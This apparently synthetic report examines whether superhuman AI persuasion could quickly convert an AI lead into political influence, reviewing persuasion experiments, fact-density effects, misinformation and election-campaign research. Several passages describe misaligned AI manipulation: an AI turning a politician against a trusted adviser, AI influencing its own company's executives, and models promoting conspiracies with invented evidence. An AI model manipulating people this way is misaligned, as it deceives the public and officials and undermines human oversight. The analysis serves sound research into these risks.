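# Superhuman persuasion and negotiation as a fast route from an AI lead to political influence

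## What it means to turn an AI lead into political influence

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change minds with words better than the most skilled people can. For more than a decade, writers on AI risk have treated it as one way advanced AI, or whoever controls it, could gain power. Political scientists, economists and psychologists have studied human persuasion for much longer, in election campaigns, advertising, propaganda and diplomacy.

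Persuasion attracts interest as a route to power because it may work sooner than industrial or military strength. In this report, the leader is a state or company whose AI is well ahead of its rivals', and its capability lead is the gap between its AI and the best AI those rivals can use. The leader has this lead in software as soon as training ends, and it can run the new model at once on chips it already owns. Industrial and military strength come later because someone must first build the factories, data centres or weapons. This delay is the buildout lag. Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail*, an essay on the contest between states for advanced AI, describes robot factories multiplying until they can make millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, and economies that leave their rivals far behind "within at most a decade". That would be very fast by the standards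 of industrial history, but it may still take years.

Persuasion and negotiation don't require new factories, so the claim is that whoever leads in AI could use it to gain political influence long before their new plants are running. Political influence here means getting voters, officials or governments to decide differently than they otherwise would have. A leader that talks a government into a treaty the government already wanted has gained no influence. Experiments can show whether better AI is more persuasive. Whether more persuasive AI would soon change decisions is a separate question, and the answer depends on elections, cabinets and parliaments.

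### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an early and influential version of the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world: intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, social manipulation would let such an AI escape human control, win support and steer people towards doing what it wanted.

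The computer scientist Ernest Davis, reviewing Bostrom's book, doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom had compared a supercomputer's relation to people with a person's relation to a mouse. Davis asked what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse. An elephant's brain is far larger than a mouse's, but this gives it little extra control over what the mouse does. The doubt clearly applies to persuasion, because the result depends on the listener as well as the speaker.

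Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, shifted the idea from a single superintelligence to products that might arrive well before one, such as software that tests messages on different audiences, feeds that select what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise a human persuader on what to say next. Kokotajlo labelled the post as speculation and expected progress to be "gradual and slow". Because defences would improve too, he expected a deterioration in society's shared ability to work out what is true, "but not a massive one". He did not rule out more extreme outcomes, and he thought even small advantages were worth worrying about, since a message that spreads a tenth better than its rivals has a real advantage over time. This forecast of slow erosion offers little support for expecting an AI leader to win over a rival government within months.

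On 25 October 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on X that AI would be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", which might lead to "some very strange outcomes". Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reproduces the post beside one from October 2026 in which Elon Musk expected many people, possibly including himself, to fall to "super persuasive super intelligences". Altman was predicting the order in which abilities would arrive, and he gave no date and did not mention governments. Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman described a different worry, that if the whole world talks to one model, the model might subtly convince everyone of something without anyone intending it. The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, answered that people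 are pretty hard to persuade, and Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

"Superhuman" has a different meaning in each of these texts. The post *levels of superpersuasion* grades persuasive ability, and its "ordinary human" grade already includes the best car salesman at a local dealership. The best human experts rank above that, and Bostrom's rest-of-civilisation standard is far higher still. AI has now surpassed the experts in controlled text conversations, a result discussed in the AI research newsletter Import AI (2026). An AI can beat a champion debater in a text chat and still fall far short of Bostrom's standard.

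### Four channels and three wielders

A leader could seek influence through four channels, and each calls for different evidence.

- **Mass persuasion** works on voters or the wider public, through advertisements, posts and conversations. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of persuasion by AI, contains the basic argument for speed: ideas normally spread as some people persuade others, whereas a system that talks to millions directly could change mass opinion over a short period.
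- **Persuasion of decision-makers** aims at the few people who can sign an order, such as a minister, a general or the head of a company.
- **Bargaining** uses the leader's AI to get better terms from other states, for instance by estimating the worst deal a counterpart would accept.
- **Reliance on advice** needs no campaign at all. Officials consult the leader's AI for analysis and drafting, and its recommendations shape what they do.

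*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* (2024) distinguishes between states, which can tailor propaganda to individual weaknesses; corporations, which can alter whom and what people trust; and autonomous AI models, whose goals may conflict with those of the people who made them. The distinction is useful here because these actors start from different positions. A state has embassies and broadcasters, but foreign audiences often know who runs them. A company has users, and Sam Altman told Tyler Cowen in October 2025 that a tenth of the world would use ChatGPT that week. No foreign ministry has ever had ready access to an audience like that. But using it for politics would risk the users' trust and, with it, the company's business.

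An AI acting for itself has no embassy or customers, so it has to work through people who already use it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes one telling a busy politician that a longtime adviser is disloyal. The politician has no special reason to doubt the warning, because the AI has been right many times before. The chief of staff and a think-tank report seem to confirm it, but both have drawn on the same AI. Another post, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, names the heads of AI companies as the first and most obvious targets. In that case, the company with the capability lead might gain nothing from it, because the AI would be influencing the company's own executives.

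The line between state and company can also be unclear. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that exclusive access to advanced AI would give a small group unprecedented resources for political strategy, propaganda and searching for weak points in constitutional safeguards. That group might be executives or officials because, as Forethought notes, few people run the few organisations that build frontier AI.

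How much political influence an AI lead brings depends heavily on whether access to the persuasive AI is exclusive. *Artificial Influence* points out that if anyone can rent such an AI, a campaign might need only money, and a research lead would matter less. The researchers quoted in Import AI say that influence could consolidate among actors who are already powerful, or that cheap persuasion could help small charities, public defenders and grassroots activists compete with richer opponents.

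### Persuasion, manipulation, coercion and trade

*Persuasion*, a 2009 survey of the field evidence by the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow, defines a persuasive communication as a message from a sender who has at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. The survey leaves out payment and outright coercion. Suppose a minister is deciding whether to sign a treaty on sharing data. The AI leader persuades if it gives the minister reasons to think the treaty wise. It trades if it offers cheap access to its AI in return for a signature, and it coerces if it threatens harm unless the minister signs. It manipulates if it bypasses the minister's judgement, for example with a forged report or a message that hides who sent it.

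There is no clear line between persuasion and manipulation. An AI adviser can mention every fact that favours a treaty and omit the rest without saying anything false. Intent is not a reliable test either. *Artificial Influence* defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone meant them to. Its example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, though Google had never wanted LaMDA to convince him of that.

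These distinctions affect how quickly an AI lead can become political influence. A threat of force needs forces behind it, so military coercion is subject to the buildout lag. Trade requires something to exchange, which could be software or a physical good such as steel. Only persuasion and manipulation can work through words alone. Bargaining combines all of these, since negotiators make offers and threats while trying to change what the other side believes about them. AI can immediately improve the leader's negotiating, but it cannot supply the army or trade surplus needed to back up threats and offers.

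### Five steps from a message to a lasting decision

In every channel, the leader has to reach a person, hold their attention, change their view, turn that view into a decision, and make the decision last. Strength at one step does not make up for failure at another, so even a brilliant argument changes no votes if nobody reads it.

Mass persuasion tends to run into trouble early, at getting people's attention. Tadepalli observes that people in experiments have volunteered their attention, while a political canvasser has to win it at the door. Decision-makers are even harder to reach because secretaries and staff control access to them, but once a minister's view has changed, the decision may need only a signature. In bargaining, the counterpart is already listening but has every reason to discount what the other side says. Officials who rely on an AI adviser start the conversation themselves,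 so the actor with the AI lead no longer has to reach them or win their attention. However, the system must first earn their trust, which is slow.

AI has some clear advantages over people in changing someone's view. It can draft many replies and send whichever seems most likely to work, and it never tires or loses patience. But *Artificial Influence* points out that AI lacks the face and body people use in deciding whom to trust, and that many people distrust new technology or the company or government behind it.

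Changing people's views may also lead to a different decision from the one the persuader wanted. Upton Sinclair wrote *The Jungle* to win support for socialism. The book drew wide attention, but the public responded by demanding food safety standards instead.

Whether persuasion lasts is a separate problem. The psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues warned in 1953 that people can appear persuaded without any persistent change in what they do. How much this matters depends on the decision. A shift in opinion that fades within a month can still decide an election held in that month, but a treaty has to stay in force under the next cabinet, and perhaps the next several.

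### How researchers measure an effect

Measuring influence requires a comparison with people who did not get the message. Researchers can arrange that for thousands of voters but not for one president making one decision, so evidence on leaders and diplomacy comes mostly from case histories and from games that many players can repeat. The three units below are used in experiments and studies of large populations.

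An **attitude shift** is the change in average agreement with a statement, on a scale from 0 to 100, relative to a control group. If agreement averages 45 among people who talked to an AI and 40 in the control group, the shift is 5 percentage points. Everyone could have moved by 5 points, or one person in ten by 50. The shift doesn't measure how many votes changed, because even someone who moves 10 points, from 20 to 30, would probably still vote no. Hovland and colleagues would have called these answers opinions, meaning what people reply when asked. They kept "attitude" for an inclination to approach or avoid something, which is closer to action.

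A **standard deviation effect** is the shift in opinion divided by the standard deviation of opinion among the people studied. A 5-point shift is an effect of 0.2 if the standard deviation is 25 points, but 0.5 if people already think much alike and the standard deviation is 10. The unit allows comparison between studies that used different scales, but it makes the same shift look larger in a like-minded sample.

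The **persuasion rate** counts behaviour. It is the percentage of people who change what they do, among those who receive a message and were not already going to act that way. DellaVigna and Gentzkow write it as

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

where

- yT and yC are the shares of the treatment group and the control group who take the action, such as voting yes;
- eT and eC are the shares of each group who receive the message;
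- y0 is the share who would take the action if there were no message at all.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader promotes a chatbot before a referendum, and it argues for a yes vote in towns picked at random. In those towns, 40 percent of voters talk to it and 53 percent vote yes. In the other towns, 10 percent talk to it anyway and 50 percent vote yes. Dividing the 0.03 difference in votes by the 0.30 difference in exposure gives 0.10. Researchers can't directly observe y0, the yes share without any exposure, so they usually substitute yC, the share in the control towns. Dividing 0.10 by 1 − 0.50 then gives a persuasion rate of 20 percent. A more exact calculation subtracts the chatbot's effect in the control towns, 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, from yC. That makes y0 equal to 0.49 and the persuasion rate 19.6 percent.

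So a campaign that persuades one in five of the people it could persuade has produced a 3-point difference between the two sets of towns. If only 2 percent of voters had talked to the same chatbot, with none in the control towns, the difference would have been about 0.2 points. The persuasion rate measures how persuasive the message is among the people it reaches. The effect on an election is that rate multiplied by the share of voters reached and by the share still open to persuasion.

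Published persuasion rates can be too low or too high. When a study does not record who saw the message, DellaVigna and Gentzkow assume that everyone in the treatment group saw it and nobody in the control group did, which gives a lower bound. Their formula also assumes random exposure and the same rate for everyone. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* defines a causal rate as the probability that a person who would not have acted without the message acts with it. The paper shows that the usual measure often overstates this rate.

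## How far one conversation with an AI changes minds

Researchers know more about how a message changes the view of someone already listening than about any other step between a message and a lasting decision. They can measure this step by paying people to talk to an AI and asking for their views before and after. The most demanding experiments also compare AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, held between October 2025 and May 2026. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

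### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

In the experiments on opinion, each participant rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. Software then paired them at random with an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The pair exchanged messages for a median of 14 minutes, and the participant then rated the position again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. The persuading AIs were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on facts and evidence.

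The researchers sought strong human opponents for the AI and offered them money to perform well. They began with 132 ordinary workers from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. They also held a three-week knockout tournament among 1,154 such workers and hired 87 of the best. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters voted on which positions everyone would argue. The 19 canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers. The best four in each group except the ordinary workers won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned more per conversation the closer they came to the AI's results.

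The table gives the average attitude shift each group produced and how much further the AI moved people, both in percentage points.

| Persuaders | Hourly pay | Preparation | Their shift | AI's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | £24 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 21 days' notice, about 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of live practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
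| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points, and the best human group managed about 8. The canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, perhaps because they couldn't use their faces and voices in a text chat as they normally do. Even the highest of Hackenburg and colleagues' 318 estimates for individual laypeople and debaters was only 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI in the same experiments.

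Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the human groups.

Forty-three of the debaters then returned for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them argue with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved someone. They could also look up what the AI would have written in their place at any point in an old transcript. Afterward they wrote longer messages with more facts, but the average shift they produced rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Compared with the AI in the same round of experiments, they trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

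### Why the AI wins: speed, length and claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues favour an explanation that starts with typing speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The extra text had room for more facts, and the AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, a count known as the persuader's claim density. They propose that people's views shift further when they meet more claims.

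To test this, the researchers made the AI wait about 92 seconds before each reply and held its messages to an average of 55 words. Its claim density dropped to about 12, and its estimated advantage over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). People stayed in conversation for as many turns as before, so shorter contact can't explain the drop. Participants' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about 7.

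Across all the experiments, groups of persuaders that made more claims also tended to shift people's views more. Differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasion among the 13 groups of humans and AIs.

This is good evidence that speed and length matter. The evidence that they work by letting the AI make more claims is weaker, because the researchers varied speed and length directly and the number of claims changed only as a result. The number of claims alone also doesn't explain why the slowed AI did no better than the debaters. It still made about 12 claims per conversation, while the debaters made fewer than five, even after coaching raised their count by about 1.6, or 54 percent. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or they had some other strength that the count doesn't include.

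It is also unclear why more claims would persuade people. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. Or people may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell these possibilities apart. The explanation matters for defending against such persuasion, because listeners who are merely impressed by quantity might learn to discount it.

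### Training and instructions matter more than size

The instruction to rely on facts came from an earlier and larger set of experiments. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They wanted to find out what makes one AI more persuasive than another, which bears directly on how much a capability lead is worth.

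Larger models, as measured by the computing power used in their initial training, were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase added only about 1.6 points. At that rate, a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the largest then available would gain about 3.2 points. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, could make a bigger difference. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the two were the same size. The March version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3, both probably much larger.

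Instructions also mattered. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points on average, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6. Some well-known techniques did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which recasts a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences. Persuasion again rose with the number of claims, by about 0.3 points for each additional claim.

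Personalisation had surprisingly little effect. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics. This added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1 point. The results give little support to the idea that an AI persuades by knowing its target's weaknesses, at least when it has only the sort of facts a survey collects. Someone's private messages might be more useful, but the experiments did not include them.

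The result most clearly relevant to an AI leader is that a small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, became as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with help from a second model. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B, and it is small enough to run on a laptop. The researchers trained the second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change minds. At each turn Llama drafted at least 12 replies and the second model picked the most promising, which raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9. The same method added only 0.6 points to the big companies' models. If a small model can catch up this easily, a lead in persuasion may not last as long as a lead in general ability.

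The leading companies' models also differ little in persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on Americans in August and November 2025. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 the least, but in the August test they were less than 4 points apart on immigration, and both beat a campaign video. Chen and colleagues also tested the earlier instruction to use facts, word for word. In August it slightly helped Claude, Gemini and Grok but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points, so the instruction does not make every model more persuasive.

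Progress over time also looks modest. GPT-4o shifted people's views by nearly 12 points in spring 2025, and a group of mostly newer models shifted them by about 13 in the contest with experts. The comparison is rough because the issues and samples differed, but it doesn't suggest that AI's persuasiveness is growing as fast as its ability to write software or prove theorems.

### False claims persuade about as well as true ones

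An AI can persuade people by making many claims, even if some of them are false. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated fact-checker to rate 466,769 claims, and it rated 81 percent as more accurate than not. But the methods that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent.

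The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of the AI having to keep producing facts at great speed. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

Listeners are poorly protected against false claims, partly because they can't look up 37 claims in a quarter of an hour. In the contest with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or invented things (correlation 0.05).

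Persuading people of something wholly false is a harder test for AI. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI then argued for or against it. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it, and the difference in size between the two effects was within the range of chance. The public version of GPT-4o gave similar results. Participants rated the AI as more informative and more collaborative when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it.

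The same experiments also had two more reassuring results. When participants then talked with an AI that corrected the false claims, they believed the theory less than they had at the start. And simply telling the AI to use only accurate arguments cut the gain in belief to 4.6 points, while the AI that argued against conspiracies remained about as effective as before. Part of this reduction came from the AI sometimes abandoning its task and arguing against the theory. The remaining gain came largely from true statements arranged to mislead, which a fact-checker examining claims one at a time would miss.

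How much a model will mislead on request depends on the company that trained it. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues tried four newer models and told them they could invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Such safeguards hinder outsiders who rent the model, but the company that built it could remove them.

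Costello and colleagues also asked participants to draft a social media post about the theory and say whether they would share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in its favour fell by 24 points. When an AI successfully argued for it, that share rose by at most 9 points, which could be due to chance. People seem to be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe. If so, a campaign built on falsehoods would struggle to get its converts to spread its message.

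### Why other experiments gave different answers

Earlier research found AI about as persuasive as people. In experiments with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, reported in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, reading a single AI-written message moved people by 2 to 4 points, about as much as a message by an ordinary person. A 2025 meta-analysis, *The Persuasive Power of LLMs*, combined 12 comparisons from eight studies with 20,184 participants and found a negligible average difference between AI and human persuaders, 0.01 standard deviations. *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* (Huang and Wang, 2023) also found rough parity across 121 experiments, though its "AI agents" included virtual assistants and robot journalists that could not argue as current chatbots do.

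Results varied widely across the studies in the 2025 meta-analysis, so an average difference near zero doesn't mean that AI and people were equally persuasive in every study. The studies also predate the models in the contest with experts.

Conversation also seems to make AI more persuasive. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a chat was more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one. But their studies were much smaller, and a small sample can easily miss a gain of about 3 points, the size Hackenburg and colleagues found for conversation.

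*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that tailoring matters more. The study set up short debates and gave some debaters basic facts about their opponent. When GPT-4 had those facts and the two sides were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human debater 64.4 percent of the time. That figure compares an AI with a person, while the much smaller gain of 0.4 points compares AIs that had personal data with AIs that did not. The second comparison isolates the effect of the data and rests on far more conversations.

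The subject makes a large difference. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, had AI models argue for a leading candidate in three national elections. The effect was modest in the United States, where, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale in about six minutes. That was still around four times the average effect of television and online advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland the shift was about 10 points.

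Americans in 2024 had probably already heard so much about the two candidates that a chatbot could add little. Another experiment by the same team supports this explanation. When Massachusetts was voting on whether to legalise psychedelics, AI moved opinion there by roughly 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*. So Americans are hard to persuade about presidential candidates they already know, but not unusually hard to persuade in general. Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, so their figures probably overstate how far an AI could move convinced believers or sceptics.

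Some differences between results come from the unit of measurement. Chen and colleagues report that AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20 points, against 13.5 for a campaign video. These are changes in the percentage of people who supported the policy at all, not attitude shifts, so the 20 points can't be compared directly with the 3.9 points from the presidential election. Some of the AI's advantage over the video may simply come from having more time with the listener, since the video lasted 30 to 60 seconds and a typical chat contained over 600 words from the AI.

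Nearly all this work uses typed text. One exception is a study in *PNAS* led by the political scientist Ethan Busby, in which AI callers telephoned about 4,300 American adults and argued with them about defence spending or aid to the poor. Dolan (2026), in *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*, reports that whether the caller sounded like a man or a woman made no meaningful difference. People shifted more on defence than on aid, and women tended to be more open to changing their minds than men. The team's summary, *The Sound of Persuasion*, also reports no overall effect of voice, but describes a penalty for female-sounding callers whose position clashed with gender stereotypes. The study shows that AI can hold such arguments by telephone. But every caller was an AI, so it can't show whether AI would be more persuasive than a skilled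 person on the phone, as it is in text.

### From opinions to signatures and donations

Political influence requires people to act, and a change of opinion doesn't reliably predict whether they will. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. To sign, people had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation with the AI raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

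Across 15 combinations of model and instruction, the effect on opinions was almost unrelated to the effect on signatures, with a correlation of 0.05. Focusing on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight strategies for getting a signature. It still added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 when the AI could mix all the strategies. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

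Claim density may explain how AI changes people's minds, but it explains less about how AI gets sympathisers to act, because almost every approach the researchers tried did that reasonably well. For a leader that wants petition signatures or donations, the main difficulty may be starting the conversation at all.

The contest with experts also included a test of behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues paid 18 canvassers from AppcoUK £140 an hour to raise money for Save the Children by text chat. The firm had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people gave 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser and 21.3 pence more after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to describe what donations achieve. Giving up part of an unexpected pound is a small sacrifice, so the result is weak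 evidence of how someone would treat a large donation or a vote.

### Most of the effect fades within months

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed some participants again a month after their 2025 experiments and found that 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect on their views remained. In Lin and colleagues' election experiments, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to a research summary of their paper.

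Most of the persuasive effect faded over a longer follow-up. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people from the contest with experts, and 2,782 of them rated the policy positions again, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. As for donations, people who had talked to the AI or to a canvasser gave no detectably larger share of a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later.

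That any effect survived is slightly surprising, since people rarely remember one online chat for most of a year. The surviving 1.9 points also count against the possibility that participants merely told the researchers what the researchers wanted to hear. But the loss matters more for political influence, because an actor with an AI lead could keep perhaps a third of one conversation's effect until a vote a month away. To influence a much later vote, it would have to keep talking to people, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or whether people tire of them.

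### What paid conversations with strangers leave out

Everyone in these experiments had volunteered, and in most of the experiments the researchers paid them. Few people would spend 14 minutes on a political message they hadn't asked for. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages usually differ far more in how many people they reach than in how much they persuade each person.

Participants also heard only the AI's side, with no rival answering its claims during the conversation and no friends or party leaders replying the next day. The conspiracy experiments suggest such replies could matter a lot, since one further conversation correcting the AI's claims more than reversed the gain in belief.

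The human persuaders also worked under some handicaps. They could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. These rules kept AI-written messages out of the human side of the contest, but a campaign worker with a folder of ready answers would be faster than the debaters were. The persuaders did not include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, or anyone the participant already knew. People give weight to a friend's or a doctor's advice because of who is giving it, and a contest between strangers leaves that advantage out.

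People may not resist an AI even if they know it is one. In the contest with experts, nobody told participants that they were talking to an AI, but participants in the election experiments knew that an AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), and many still shifted their views. So far, labeling messages as AI-written has not made them less persuasive.

The participants were members of the public who had nothing at stake in their answers. An official deciding on a treaty has advisers who check claims, colleagues who object and a career that may suffer from a bad decision. No experiment of this kind has had an AI talk with such an official about a decision they were going to make.

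## What election campaigns show about the limits of mass persuasion

Election campaigns are a better guide than paid conversations to how well an actor with an AI lead could sway a whole electorate, because in a real election nobody pays voters to listen and opponents respond. Political scientists have been measuring the effects of campaigns since 1940 and have mostly found them to be small.

### The minimal-effects tradition

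When Franklin Roosevelt ran for a third term in 1940, a team from Columbia University followed the campaign in Erie County, Ohio. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet directed 15 local interviewers and studied 2,400 voters, according to Out of the Question's *Classic Media Studies from the 1930s and '40s (A Sampling)*. They used a panel, which Jeřábek (2000), in *Panelové šetření*, describes as the repeated study of the same group of people. A panel can show which voters changed their minds and what they thought before, while separate polls can show only the overall change in a candidate's support.

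Their book, *The People's Choice*, distinguishes three effects of a campaign. It can activate people by turning a vague leaning into a decision, reinforce a decision they have already made, or convert them from one side to the other. Conversion happened least often. Political scientists came to call this pattern minimal effects, meaning that campaigns change few votes on balance.

Many later scholars rejected the idea. One common objection was that both sides' advertising might work well without changing the totals, because each side's gains offset the other's. Researchers could not settle this with the Erie County data, since everyone there lived through both campaigns. They can use a field experiment instead, randomly choosing which voters a real campaign will contact and comparing them with similar voters it does not contact.

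*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 such studies and added nine new ones. In the pooled studies, letters, calls, visits and advertisements in the last two months before a general election changed the vote by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.29 to 0.55, and even the upper end is only about one voter in 175.

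Kalla and Broockman's own studies tested face-to-face conversation, which ought to be the most persuasive kind of contact. Working America, a canvassing organisation, first enrolled voters in what looked like an ordinary opinion survey. Its canvassers then knocked on their doors and delivered either a political message or an unrelated one, and later surveys asked everyone who had answered the door how they would vote. Combining these results with earlier ones on personal contact close to an election gave an average effect of 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

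The effect of campaigning depended on its timing. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, canvassing that began in late August raised support for the Democrat by about 6 points, but the gain had disappeared by election day. When the canvassers repeated the programme in the final weeks, it had no detectable effect. Television advertisements for Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, raised his support by about 5 points, but that gain was gone within a week.

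Each of these experiments measured the effect of roughly one extra contact, and Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that many tiny effects might add up over a whole campaign. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing a whole campaign. For eight months in 2020, an $8.9 million social media programme urged voters in five battleground states to reject Donald Trump and choose Joe Biden. It had no average effect on turnout. Turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. These figures don't measure vote choice, so some people may have switched sides undetected.

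### What the best advertisement can do

Advertisements have small effects even on people who watch them from start to finish. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck) reports 59 experiments run with 34,000 Americans between March and November 2016. Each week, some people watched one or two current presidential advertisements and others watched one for car insurance, and then all of them answered questions about the candidates. The political advertisements moved a candidate's rating by 0.05 on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. The change in voting intentions could be due to chance.

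Campaigns now run similar tests themselves. For *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (2024), Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues obtained every relevant test that the firm Swayable had run for Democratic and left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020, so campaigns couldn't leave out their failures. The 146 experiments tested 617 advertisements on over 500,000 people. The average advertisement moved voting intentions by 2.3 points in 2018, 1.2 points in the 2020 congressional and state races, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects outside a survey.

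Some advertisements were clearly better than others, with the standard deviation of their true effects about half the average effect. But neither academic theories nor campaign professionals' rules of thumb could reliably predict which would work best. Features that predicted success in 2018 often failed to do so in 2020.

An AI that could predict which advertisements work best would therefore be worth money to a campaign, but the gain would be limited. In the 2020 presidential race, advertisements had an average effect of 0.8 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the effects follow a bell curve, only about one advertisement in 40 would move people by more than 1.4 points, which is two standard deviations above the average. So even excellent selection wouldn't quite double the effect of an ordinary presidential advertisement. To do much better, a leader in AI would need a different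 kind of message, such as conversations.

### Where campaigns do change votes

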